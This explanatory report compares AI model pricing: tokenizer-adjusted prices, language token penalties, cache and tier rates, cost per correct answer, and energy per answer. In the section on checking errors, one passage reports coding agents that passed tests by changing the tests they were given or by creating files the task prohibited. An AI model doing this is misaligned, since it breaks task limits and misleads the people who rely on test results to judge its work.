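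SemiAnalysis argues that power is often a tighter limit than capital for new sites. An operator then has to know whether a figure per megawatt uses measured power or provisioned power, which the owner sets aside for a machine. In Verma's test of Qwen3 32B, the H100 drew 446 watts, but a cautious owner sets aside the full 700. The chip produces 3.3 million tokens per second per megawatt of measured chip power, but only 2.1 million per megawatt set aside. The electricity bill depends on measured power, while the number of chips that fit on the site depends on provisioned power. An operator can close part of the gap by capping each chip's power, or by installing more chips than the supply could run at full load and relying on them not to peak together.

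## Is a token the same unit at every provider?

Each model family has its own tokenizer, so a million tokens can cover more text at one company than at another. As a result, the same document can cost different amounts to process on two models with the same list price.

### How two tokenizers split one sentence

Engineers build most tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with a large collection of text split into single characters or bytes. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, merges them into one, and repeats this until its vocabulary, the set of distinct pieces, reaches a chosen size. Strings that are common in the collection become single tokens, and rare strings take several. Each company chooses its own collection and vocabulary size. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries and GPT-4o's has about 200,000.

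*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares tokenizers on the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." It has 12 words and two punctuation marks, so keeping every word whole would take 14 tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer produces 15 and Llama 2's produces 18. GPT-4's count would result if only *hedgehog* were split, into *hedge* and *hog*. Llama 2's would result if *fox* were split into *fo* and *x*, and *hedgehog* into *h*, *edge*, *h* and *og*.

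If two providers each charged $5 per million tokens, and one used GPT-4's tokenizer and the other Llama 2's, the second would charge 20% more for this sentence. A buyer can correct for this by counting the same text with both:

$$\text{effective price} = \text{list price} \times \frac{\text{tokens the model needs for a text}}{\text{tokens a reference tokenizer needs for it}}$$

With GPT-4's tokenizer as the reference, the two $5 prices become $5 and $6. Any tokenizer can be the reference, as long as it is the same for every model in the comparison.

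### Ratios for real text

Bianconi's *Stop comparing price per million tokens* (May 2026) applied this correction to five models. Bianconi works for TensorZero, which makes software for sending requests to many providers and tracking the cost, so the company gains if buyers distrust price lists. His test is easy to repeat, though. He sent identical inputs to the token-counting services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The inputs were the *Iliad* as plain text, YAML and JSON (two formats for structured data) from a specification by the internet company Cloudflare, cut to two million characters, and 100 invented tool definitions, which describe the programs a model may call.

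The table gives each model's token count relative to GPT-5.4's, and the input price per million tokens before and after the correction:

| Model | Text | YAML | JSON | Tools | List price | Effective price, text | Effective price, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.82 | $2.00 | $2.12 | $3.64 |
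| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 2.06 | $3.00 | $3.51 | $6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 2.06 | $5.00 | $5.85 | $10.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.65 | $5.00 | $7.85 | $13.25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is 15% cheaper than GPT-5.4 on plain text but 46% more expensive on tool definitions. Claude Opus 4.7 has twice GPT-5.4's list price but costs 5.3 times as much on tool definitions. Some of the gap on tool definitions may arise because each provider adds text when it presents the definitions to its model, and the counting services probably count that text.

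Bianconi used one source for each kind of text. Roberts and colleagues, who had no product to sell, ran a broader test of ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, with 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters for each kind. The average number of characters per token differed between the best and worst tokenizers by 20% to 50% on essays, code, web pages and most other text, and by a factor of two on emojis and long strings of digits. The gap of 17% to 25% between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on text, YAML and JSON fits these results. Roberts and colleagues tested Claude models only up to version 4.5, so their results do not cover Opus 4.7.

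The same study also tested the rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of a word. On the 5,000 most common English words, the Claude and Gemini tokenizers averaged well over 0.75 words per token. DeepSeek's and Mistral's averaged about 0.6 on the 10,000 most common. For words drawn at random from a dictionary database, the average fell to between 0.35 and 0.45, so a text full of rare words can need nearly twice as many tokens as the rule implies.

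### A price rise missing from the price list

When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the list price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It also changed the tokenizer. On the *Iliad*, the ratio to GPT-5.4 rose from 1.17 to 1.57:

$$\frac{1.57}{1.17} \approx 1.34$$

The effective price of plain text therefore rose from $5.85 to $7.85, or 34%.

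Anthropic disclosed this in its announcement, put the increase at 0% to 35% depending on the content, and gave better text processing as the reason. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a larger increase of 46% for Opus 4.7's own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), from 5,039 tokens with the old tokenizer to 7,335 with the new one. The token count of a 30-page PDF rose by only 8%.

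Actual bills rose by less than a third when OpenRouter customers moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, according to Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, which used more than a million of their requests. OpenRouter could compare both models on a fixed scale because it keeps its own count, in which every four ordinary characters make one token.

| Prompt size, in OpenRouter's tokens | Increase in billed tokens for the same text | Change in cost |
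|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +15.3% |

Short prompts became slightly cheaper because Opus 4.7 wrote much shorter answers to them. For longer prompts, Summerville attributes the smaller rise in cost to caching, since most of the extra tokens were cheap cached ones. Caching alone can't explain it, because if new input, cached input and output all grew by a third, the bill would grow by a third however much of the text was cached. The customers' mix of tokens must have changed too, probably towards more cached text, so the 34% is the better estimate for unchanged work.

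### Do current models still differ?

Anthropic has kept the new tokenizer. Playcode, which sells an AI tool for building apps, counted the tokens in 16 files in summer 2026 and checked the counts against paid requests. For one text, Anthropic billed 2,541 input tokens with Opus 4.6 and 3,191 with each of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The new tokenizer produced 1.40 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for English prose, 1.50 times as many for Python code and 1.73 times as many for TypeScript code.

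Academic papers have also found that some Claude models use more tokens than other models for the same English text. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) counted 84,000 tokens for a collection of English texts with the tokenizer of the fifth Claude generation, and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others it tested. The multilingual benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) found that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 fit 3.1 characters of English into a token, while other model families fit 4.2 to 4.8.

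The newest Claude models probably use this tokenizer too. Anthropic's November 2026 price list puts a standard tool definition at 325 tokens on "Claude 4.7 and later models", 33% more than the 244 tokens on earlier models.

Other companies' tokenizers differ less in how many tokens they need. On code, Playcode found that Gemini's needed 16% to 23% more tokens than OpenAI's, and Grok's 5% to 11% more. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found that the least efficient tokenizer in its sample needed 1.09 to 1.21 times as many tokens as the most efficient, depending on the programming language. Playcode's ratio for TypeScript was much higher, at 1.73, so the paper's sample probably left out Claude's new tokenizer.

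Energy per token needs the same correction as price per token. Suppose two models each use 0.3 joules per output token, but one splits the same text into 1.5 times as many tokens. That model uses 0.45 joules to write text that the other writes with 0.3 joules.

### Languages

Token counts differ much more between languages than they do between providers for English text. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) cites two 2023 studies that documented this. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues showed that speakers of many languages paid more as a result and got less useful answers.

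Arimbur and colleagues measured what newer tokenizers have changed. They took 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India, and divided each language's token count by the English count for the same sentences:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
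| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Median of 25 languages and scripts | 4.98 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.53 |

GPT-4's tokenizer had few entries for Indian scripts, so it split Hindi into roughly one token per character. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary removed most of the extra tokens for Hindi, but none for Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki. The tokenizer that Sarvam, an Indian company, built for these languages stays at or below 2.5 for all of them. Mizo needs almost twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer even though it uses Latin letters, probably because little Mizo text exists online.

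A new model may use an older model's tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models kept DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary, so the penalties in the table still apply.

They estimated the cost of a hypothetical customer-support bot that uses GPT-4o to handle 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At the exchange rate they used, the bot would cost $600 a month in English, about $944 in Hindi and about $3,000 in Odia. The estimate assumes that the whole conversation is in the customer's language. Keeping the bot's instructions in English would shrink the gap, because their token count would be the same whatever the customer's language.

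Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters, which used to save tokens. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi in Latin letters needed 40% as many tokens as the same text in its own script. With GPT-4o's, it needs 8% more.

Buyers comparing providers should compare token counts for the same document, because ratios to English can mislead. A tokenizer that uses many tokens for English will have lower ratios for other languages. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, French needed 1.45 times as many tokens as English with the Claude 5 tokenizer and 1.31 times as many with Tekken, a tokenizer from Mistral. Those ratios are similar, but the French texts took 72% more tokens with Claude's tokenizer (122,000) than with Mistral's (71,000).

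For some languages, the choice of tokenizer affects cost more than most differences in list price do. *Token-as-a-Utility* found that Tamil needs 7.65 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's vocabulary and 1.47 times as many with the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Token counts for the same Tamil or Khmer text differed more than fivefold across the tokenizers in the paper's sample.

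### One model, many prices

Even with the tokenizer fixed, a model has many prices. These are the rates for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, per million tokens, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Type of token | Batch (jobs that can wait) | Standard | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.50 | $1 | $2 |
| New input | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| Input written to the cache | $6.25 | $12.50 | $25 |
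| Output | $25 | $50 | $100 |
| Output, if the prompt is over 272,000 tokens | $37.50 | $75 | $150 |

A buyer who knows this as "a $10 model" could pay anything from 50 cents to $150 per million tokens.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because decode uses the chip less efficiently than prefill. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculated the difference for one model on one chip, with 2,048 tokens of context. An output token cost 285 times as much as an input token when the server handled one request, and 13 times as much when it handled 70 at once. Price lists use a single ratio, five to one for GPT-6 Astra, so they can't follow the provider's costs as load changes from hour to hour.

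**Cached input.** Companies discount cached tokens by different amounts, and Anthropic's discount also varies by model. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens on older models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price for text stored for five minutes and twice the input price for text stored for an hour, so storing text for an hour saves money only once the text has been reused twice.

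These discounts can decide which of two models looks cheaper. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list prices, but Fable's cached input is cheaper. The table assumes that both models kept their predecessors' tokenizers and applies Playcode's ratio of 1.5 for typical English coding requests. The last row uses Wickham's assumed mix for coding agents, with 20 input tokens for every output token and 95% of the input cached, and leaves out the charge for writing to the cache.

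| Per million tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2, list price | Claude Fable 5.2, effective price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $8 | $8 | $12 |
| Cached input | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Output | $40 | $40 | $60 |
| Average for a coding agent | $2.65 | $2.47 | $3.70 |

At list prices, Fable is 7% cheaper than Astra for the coding agent. When prices are compared for the same text, Fable is 40% more expensive, although its cached input is still cheaper. The comparison leaves out how much text each model writes to finish a job, which can affect the cost more than anything in the table.

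**Reasoning.** Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives one output price for "response and reasoning", and OpenAI and Anthropic also bill reasoning tokens at the output price. A price list can't show how many reasoning tokens a request will use. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra for the same drawing at three settings of reasoning effort and paid 12 cents, 18 cents and 89 cents.

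The same text can have different token counts, even when it comes from the same model. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) points out that a model can generate the same string as different sequences of tokens, such as *hedgehog* as two tokens in one answer and three in another. Two users can therefore send the same prompt to the same model, receive identical answers, and pay different amounts.

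GPT-6 Luna, Meta's Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 all cost $0.10 per million input tokens for short prompts and more for long ones. Luna's price doubles above 272,000 tokens, Ember's triples above 200,000 and Haiku's rises fivefold above 100,000. Anthropic applies Haiku's higher price to the whole request, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 1 cent and a prompt of 101,000 costs about 5 cents. A text reaches these limits sooner if the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. An English text of 320,000 characters comes to about 103,000 tokens at the 3.1 characters per token that *M-GATE* found for Claude 4.7 and 4.8, but about 76,000 at 4.2 characters per token.

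Each provider has its own rules for converting images and audio into tokens. A large screenshot that Willison gave Claude took 1,578 tokens with Opus 4.6 and 4,744 with Opus 4.7, because the newer model processes images at higher resolution. Some models also have a higher price per token for audio than for text. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 costs $32 per million input tokens for audio and $4 for text.

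The price of a token can depend on where and when it is processed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge 10% more on many models for customers who need their data processed in a particular region. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours.

### Introductory prices

Google launched its two flagship models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and announced from the start that these prices would end on 30 November 2026. On 1 December they doubled to $4 and $20 (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). Prices for cached input and the batch and priority tiers doubled too. Google had given the discount as a 50% credit on net spending, so the higher prices were in a sense the list prices all along.

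The change also widened the price gap between Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a smaller model. Hydrogen's input price stayed at $1.50, which was 25% less than Argon's in November and 62.5% less in December.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. It said the offer would end on 31 August, but Playcode found the lower price still in force on 2 September. Playcode also found that Sonnet 5 splits the same text into more tokens, 1.50 times OpenAI's count against 1.14 times for Sonnet 4.6. For text that OpenAI would count as a million tokens, the input price therefore fell only 12%, from $3.42 to $3.00. If the list price returned to $3, the same text would cost $4.50, 32% more than with Sonnet 4.6.

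### When list prices are comparable

Two list prices are comparable when they cover the same model, tokenizer, service tier and mix of token types. The clearest case is an open model that several companies host. Its tokenizer comes with it, so a host that charges half as much per token charges half as much for the same text. Even then, the FinOps Foundation's *GenAI FinOps*, a guide for people who manage technology spending, warns that hosts can differ in numerical precision, speed and the longest conversation they accept.

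Per-token prices are often comparable within a model family too. Willison cites a test by William Liu in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Luna, produced identical token counts for each of 31 files. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Luna's per-token prices is therefore also a gap in the price of processing the same text.

To compare prices across model families, a buyer can count the tokens in a sample of their own documents with each provider's counting service and multiply each count by that provider's list price. Playcode found that Anthropic's service predicted the billed input exactly. Correcting for token counts matters most when list prices are close. In English, the correction rarely changes a price by more than a factor of two, whereas Arimbur and colleagues found that a hypothetical support bot would cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam's largest model.

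## Should cost be counted per token or per completed task?

A model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it writes many of them or often gets the answer wrong. Suppose two models answer the same maths questions. The first costs $2 per million output tokens, writes 30,000 tokens per answer and gets 60% right. The second costs $10 per million, writes 4,000 tokens per answer and gets 80% right. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, each answer costs 6 cents with the first model and 4 cents with the second. Each correct answer costs 10 cents with the first and 5 cents with the second, even though the second model's tokens cost five times as much.

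A model with a higher price per token can cost less per completed task. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its tokens cost 67% more than those of the smaller Claude Sonnet, but it needed 76% fewer of them to reach the same result. The investor Tunguz calculated that work costing $1 on Sonnet would cost 40 cents on Opus.

### Cost per correct answer

Gao and colleagues, whose *Token Arena* benchmark compares the services that host models, combine price, length and accuracy in one figure:

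$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{p \times T}{A}$$

The cost per correct answer is $pT/A$, where $p$ is the price per token, $T$ is the number of tokens the model uses to reach a solution, and $A$ is the share of questions it answers correctly. Replacing the price with joules per token gives joules per correct answer. Multiplying by $T$ also corrects for differences between tokenizers.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derive the division by accuracy from repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $R$ on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones, and let $n$ be the expected number of attempts until the first success. The user always makes one attempt. With probability $1 - R$ it fails, and the user is back at the start:

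$$n = 1 + (1 - R)\,n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{1}{R}$$

If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $R$, a correct answer costs $C/R$ on average, a measure called the cost-of-pass. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs 1.67 attempts on average, so at 6 cents an attempt a correct answer costs 10 cents. If the model can never solve the problem, the cost is infinite.

### When retrying doesn't help

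The derivation applies to one problem at a time, but Gao and colleagues divide by the average accuracy over a whole test, which can give a much lower figure. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average accuracy on the two is 50%, which suggests two attempts per correct answer. But the first problem takes 1.1 attempts on average and the second takes 10, so the mean is 5.6. In the extreme case where a model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, retrying wastes money.

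Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by adding a human expert. They calculate the cost-of-pass separately for each problem, use the expert's fee wherever that is cheaper, and average the results. They ran ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of problems. These are some of the expected costs per problem:

| Model | Two-digit addition | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition maths (AIME 2024) |
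|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.0007 | $10.43 | $8.67 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |
| OpenAI o1 | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |

The smallest model is about 400 times cheaper than o1 at addition, which every model does well, but more than five times as expensive on competition maths. Most of the money in the last two columns goes to the expert, who takes over where the model fails. When Erol and colleagues recalculated the costs using expert pay rates in India, o3-mini's cost on competition maths fell from $2.03 to $0.49, although its token price was unchanged. Cheap models also became slightly more attractive, because their failures cost less to fix.

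An average cost also leaves out the risk of needing many attempts. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time has the same cost-of-pass as one that costs 9 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. But the first needs more than 22 attempts in about one case in ten, while the second needs more than two in one case in a hundred. This difference matters to anyone waiting for the answer, and Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for it.

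### What it costs to find the errors

Dividing by accuracy also assumes that recognising a wrong answer costs nothing. Erol and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Llama 3.1 8B to answer the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond at random. It should be right about a quarter of the time, so a correct answer costs about four guesses, or $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best model that isn't guessing at random. But the guesses are of no use without a way to check them, because they don't reveal which answer is right.

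One remedy that Erol and colleagues suggest is to count only several correct answers in a row. Three in a row would not be enough here. A random guesser manages it once in 64 tries, which still costs only about 1 cent. They also suggest adding the cost of checking and of failures to the formula, which deals with the problem more directly. If $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $h$ the cost of checking it, $m$ the share of errors that the check misses and $L$ the loss from each missed error, then

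$$\text{cost per accepted answer} = \frac{c + h + (1 - A)\,m\,L}{A + (1 - A)\,m}$$

The denominator is the share of attempts that pass the check, whether they are right or wrong. With free and perfect checking, $h$ and $m$ are zero and the formula reduces to $c/A$. Here it is for two invented models:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
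| **Cost per accepted answer if:** | | |
| errors are free to spot | $0.04 | $0.11 |
| a person checks every answer perfectly for $1 | $2.04 | $1.22 |
| a 5-cent automatic check misses a fifth of errors, and each missed error costs $5 | $0.95 | $0.27 |
| nobody checks, and each error costs $5 | $2.52 | $0.60 |

The cheap model has the lower total cost only in the first case. With perfect checking, the expensive model costs less overall once a check costs more than 8 cents, which pays for six seconds of work by someone who earns $48 an hour. With the automatic check, the cheap model would still cost less if missed errors did no harm, at 12 cents against 16. But one in six of its accepted answers is wrong, compared with one in 46 for the expensive model, so the expensive model costs less overall if each missed error causes a loss of more than about 32 cents.

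Automatic checks miss some errors. *Think or Remember* (2026), a study of coding agents, found faults in six results that had passed its tests. In three, the agent had created temporary files that the task prohibited. In another, it had changed the tests it was given. A cost per passed test would count all six as successes.

### The same model on different services

*Token Arena* covers 78 endpoints from 33 providers. An endpoint is one version of a model at one provider, with its own numerical precision, software and region. Gao and colleagues timed each endpoint, recorded its prices and ran standard tests of maths, coding and reasoning on it. Nineteen of the endpoints served the same open model, GPT-OSS 120B:

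| | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens (three input tokens per output token) | $0.20 | $0.65 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition | 41.5% | 51.0% | 1.2 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.006 | $0.030 | 5.0 |
| Energy per output token, modelled | 0.18 J | 0.62 J | 3.4 |
| Energy per correct answer, modelled | 6.2 J | 38.4 J | 6.2 |

The cost per correct answer varies more than the price, partly because some endpoints are less accurate. The six that use 8-bit numbers scored an average of 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than the 13 that use 16-bit numbers. A buyer who compares only prices would miss this, because both versions have the same model name.

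The energy figures are much weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues have no access to the data centres, so they estimate energy from each chip's power rating, an assumed utilisation of 70% and the speed they measured. In their worked example for the most efficient endpoint, they multiply 0.18 joules per token by 2,900 tokens and divide by an accuracy of 0.78 to get 670 joules per correct answer. Their table lists 6.2 joules for the same endpoint. They attribute the difference to an adjustment for batch size, but the 0.18 joules already accounts for users sharing the chip. At that rate, 6.2 joules per correct answer would allow only about 27 tokens per answer, which is far too short for competition maths.

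The best endpoint also depends on the work. Gao and colleagues ranked all 78 endpoints for several uses, with a different ratio of input to output tokens for each. Seven of the top ten for chat (three input tokens per output token) dropped out of the top ten for answering questions from retrieved documents (20 to one). The token ratio accounts for only part of this change, because the rankings combine price with speed, reliability and accuracy, and weight these factors differently for each use. The ranking for coding agents assumes three output tokens per input token, but real coding agents read far more than they write, so it is a poor guide to what an agent will cost.

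### Accuracy per watt and per joule

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) examines how much work small models on personal computers could take over from data centres. The researchers ran more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on a million real chat and reasoning questions. They counted a success when a local model's answer matched or beat the reference, usually as judged by another AI model. Then they divided the success rate by the average power the chip drew.

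By this measure, the best local setup improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. The success rate rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2% to 71.3%. The remaining factor of 1.7 came from a drop in average power from 293 watts to 171 watts, calculated by dividing the success rates by the published scores.

Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes. Suppose a laptop chip draws 50 watts and answers a question in 60 seconds, while a data-centre chip draws 400 watts and answers it equally well in 5 seconds. The laptop chip gets eight times as much accuracy per watt but uses 3,000 joules, against 2,000 for the data-centre chip. *Intelligence per Watt* also reports accuracy per joule, which improved 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of 3.0 and better chips a factor of 5.9. Chips contributed much more to this gain than to the gain per watt, because newer chips are faster and also draw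 less power. The paper recommends accuracy per watt for devices that can only shed a limited amount of heat, and accuracy per joule for working within an energy budget.

On the same models, NVIDIA's B200 achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of Apple's M4 Max laptop chip. Both chips handled one question at a time. Processing questions in batches of 64 raised a data-centre chip's accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold, so the gap in normal service is far larger.

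The paper still finds a large saving from local models, because they are much smaller than the model they replace. In a simulation of 80.2 million questions over a day, software sent easy questions to small models on M4 Max chips and the rest to a model with 235 billion parameters on an H200. Perfect sorting used 80.4% less energy than sending everything to the large model, and sorting that was right 80% of the time used 64.3% less. The second saving is 80% of the first, which is what we would expect if every mistake sent an easy question to the large model. Real sorting software would also send some hard questions to small models and return wrong answers, and the simulation leaves out the cost of those wrong answers.

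### How long should a model reason?

Reasoning usually makes answers more accurate but also longer. Vellaisamy and colleagues tested whether the extra accuracy is worth the energy. They gave three models 500 maths problems (MATH-500) and 300 school science questions (ARC-Challenge), and stopped the reasoning after at most 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. They measured the energy of each request on an H100 and an H200 and calculated the number of correct answers per joule. The table turns their H100 results into joules per correct answer, with accuracy in brackets:

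| Test and model | Up to 64 tokens | Up to 256 | Up to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 1,220 J (26%) | 2,630 J (39%) | 3,420 J (69%) |
| Maths, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6,820 J (9%) | 5,220 J (23%) | 8,290 J (38%) |
| Maths, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13,600 J (6%) | 22,000 J (6%) | 20,900 J (13%) |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 303 J (90%) | 1,010 J (94%) | 1,240 J (94%) |
| Science, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 776 J (63%) | 1,400 J (73%) | 2,590 J (79%) |
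| Science, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2,710 J (28%) | 2,370 J (57%) | 2,910 J (78%) |

The longest limit was the most accurate in every row but never the cheapest per correct answer. The H200 used 17% to 28% less energy per request, but the most efficient limit for each model and test was the same on both chips.

For science questions on Qwen3-8B, the shortest limit is a sensible choice because it saves three-quarters of the energy and lowers accuracy by 4 points. For maths on the same model, the shortest limit also has the lowest energy per correct answer, but three out of four answers are wrong. Retrying would normally produce the same wrong answers, because the tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

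The energy used per additional correct answer is more useful for this choice. On maths, raising Qwen3-8B's limit from 64 to 1,024 tokens uses 2,034 more joules per question and produces 43 more correct answers per hundred questions, or about 4,750 joules per extra correct answer. That is 1.3 watt-hours, which costs about a hundredth of a cent at the US industrial electricity price. An H100 serving one request draws roughly 300 watts, so it would take 16 seconds to use that much energy, which costs 1.6 cents in chip time at $3.60 an hour. The higher limit is therefore worth the money if a correct answer is worth more than 2 cents.

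More reasoning doesn't always bring a detectable gain in accuracy. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning effort set to "high" and with the setting left out, using 30 competition maths problems and five calls per problem. High effort cost about 1 cent more per call. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. A correct answer cost 8.7 cents with high effort and 7.7 cents without the setting.

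The name of a reasoning-effort setting is also a poor guide to its cost. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview used an average of 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high. A thousand calls therefore cost $2.81 at medium effort and $1.91 at high, although the sample was only 20 conversations.

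Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer is another way to raise accuracy, at extra cost. Erol and colleagues tried this with three and four votes and found that it did not lower cost-of-pass on any of their six sets of problems. They note that voting looks better if the user cares about time, because the votes can run in parallel and take about as long as one.

### What an agent's work costs

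For agents, list prices and token counts are each misleading on their own. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, estimated the cost of each run from recorded token use and list prices. Input tokens per run varied only sevenfold between configurations, and price differences explained most of the range in cost. The cheapest configuration read 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra at medium effort but cost about 2% as much. Claude Fable 5.1 read fewer tokens than Claude Opus 5.5 but cost more, because its prices for new input, output and cache writes were 2.5 times as high and it reused less text from the cache. Cache writes made up 74% of Claude Fable 5.1's cost.

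At other times a large change in tokens barely affects the bill. Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, analysed 2,837 of his own coding tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 2.5 times as many output tokens as Opus 4.5 (an average of 2,293 against 933), but cost nearly the same per task ($2.44 against $2.56). If those token averages are per task, output accounted for only 6 cents of the $2.44 at Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million tokens. Opus 4.6 was cheaper on small and moderate tasks and 35% more expensive on major ones.

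A standard set of tests makes models easier to compare because every model does the same work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its full Intelligence Index. In mid-2026 this was $3,357 for GPT-5.5 and $4,685 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Tunguz, although the two models scored within a point of each other. List prices alone would not have shown that 40% gap. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports token use and cost separately for the same reason.

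Bigspin AI's *The Decline of Token-Level Purchasing Power* (2026) measures cost per unit of work instead of per token. It adapts the consumer price index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, to coding with Opus 4.6. The basket contains code and documentation written, files changed, pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and notes saved for later sessions. In place of a price, each item has the number of output tokens used in a period divided by the quantity of that item produced. The data came from 5,851 real sessions between 5 February and 15 April 2026.

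In mid-April a token produced 23% as much work as it had in early February, so the same basket of work took more than four times as many tokens. The 23% includes an adjustment for quality. At the end of the study, about 95% of committed lines still existed after four days, compared with 90% at the start, so Bigspin AI counted each item as worth 5% more. It converted tokens to dollars at $75 per million, three times the list price, but used that rate throughout, so the mistake doesn't affect the 23%.

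The index is weak evidence that coding became four times as expensive. It counts only output tokens, which were probably a small part of the bill if Christie's tasks are typical. The kind of work also changed during the study, and Bigspin AI strongly suspects that a shift from writing code towards thinking and explaining caused much of the rise. Because the index measures work in lines and files, an hour spent finding a one-line fix looks expensive, however valuable the fix. A consumer price index has the same problem when shoppers change what they buy, but a litre of milk is much easier to define than a finished piece of programming.

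### Who needs which denominator

Cost per token is most useful to engineers who run one model on a steady mix of requests. It is of little use for comparing different models or kinds of work, since the 25-fold energy gap between chat replies and answers to hard problems came mostly from the length of the answers.

Cost per query works well for budgeting or reporting on a service that handles many similar requests, such as a customer-support bot. It doesn't suit a service where one query may be a greeting and another may start hours of coding.

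Developers choosing a model for a task with checkable answers need to know each model's accuracy and its cost per correct answer. If a program can test every result, a cheap model with many retries may be the best choice. For medical or legal questions, where an expert has to check the answers, accuracy matters far more than the price of tokens.

A company that pays for finished work should count everything needed to finish it, including failed runs and people's time. Suppose an agent's run costs $2.50 and an engineer paid $90 an hour spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. The review costs $15, so the completed task costs $17.50. Halving the token price would save $1.25, while an agent whose work took two minutes less to review would save $3.

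## How fast have AI prices fallen for the same quality?

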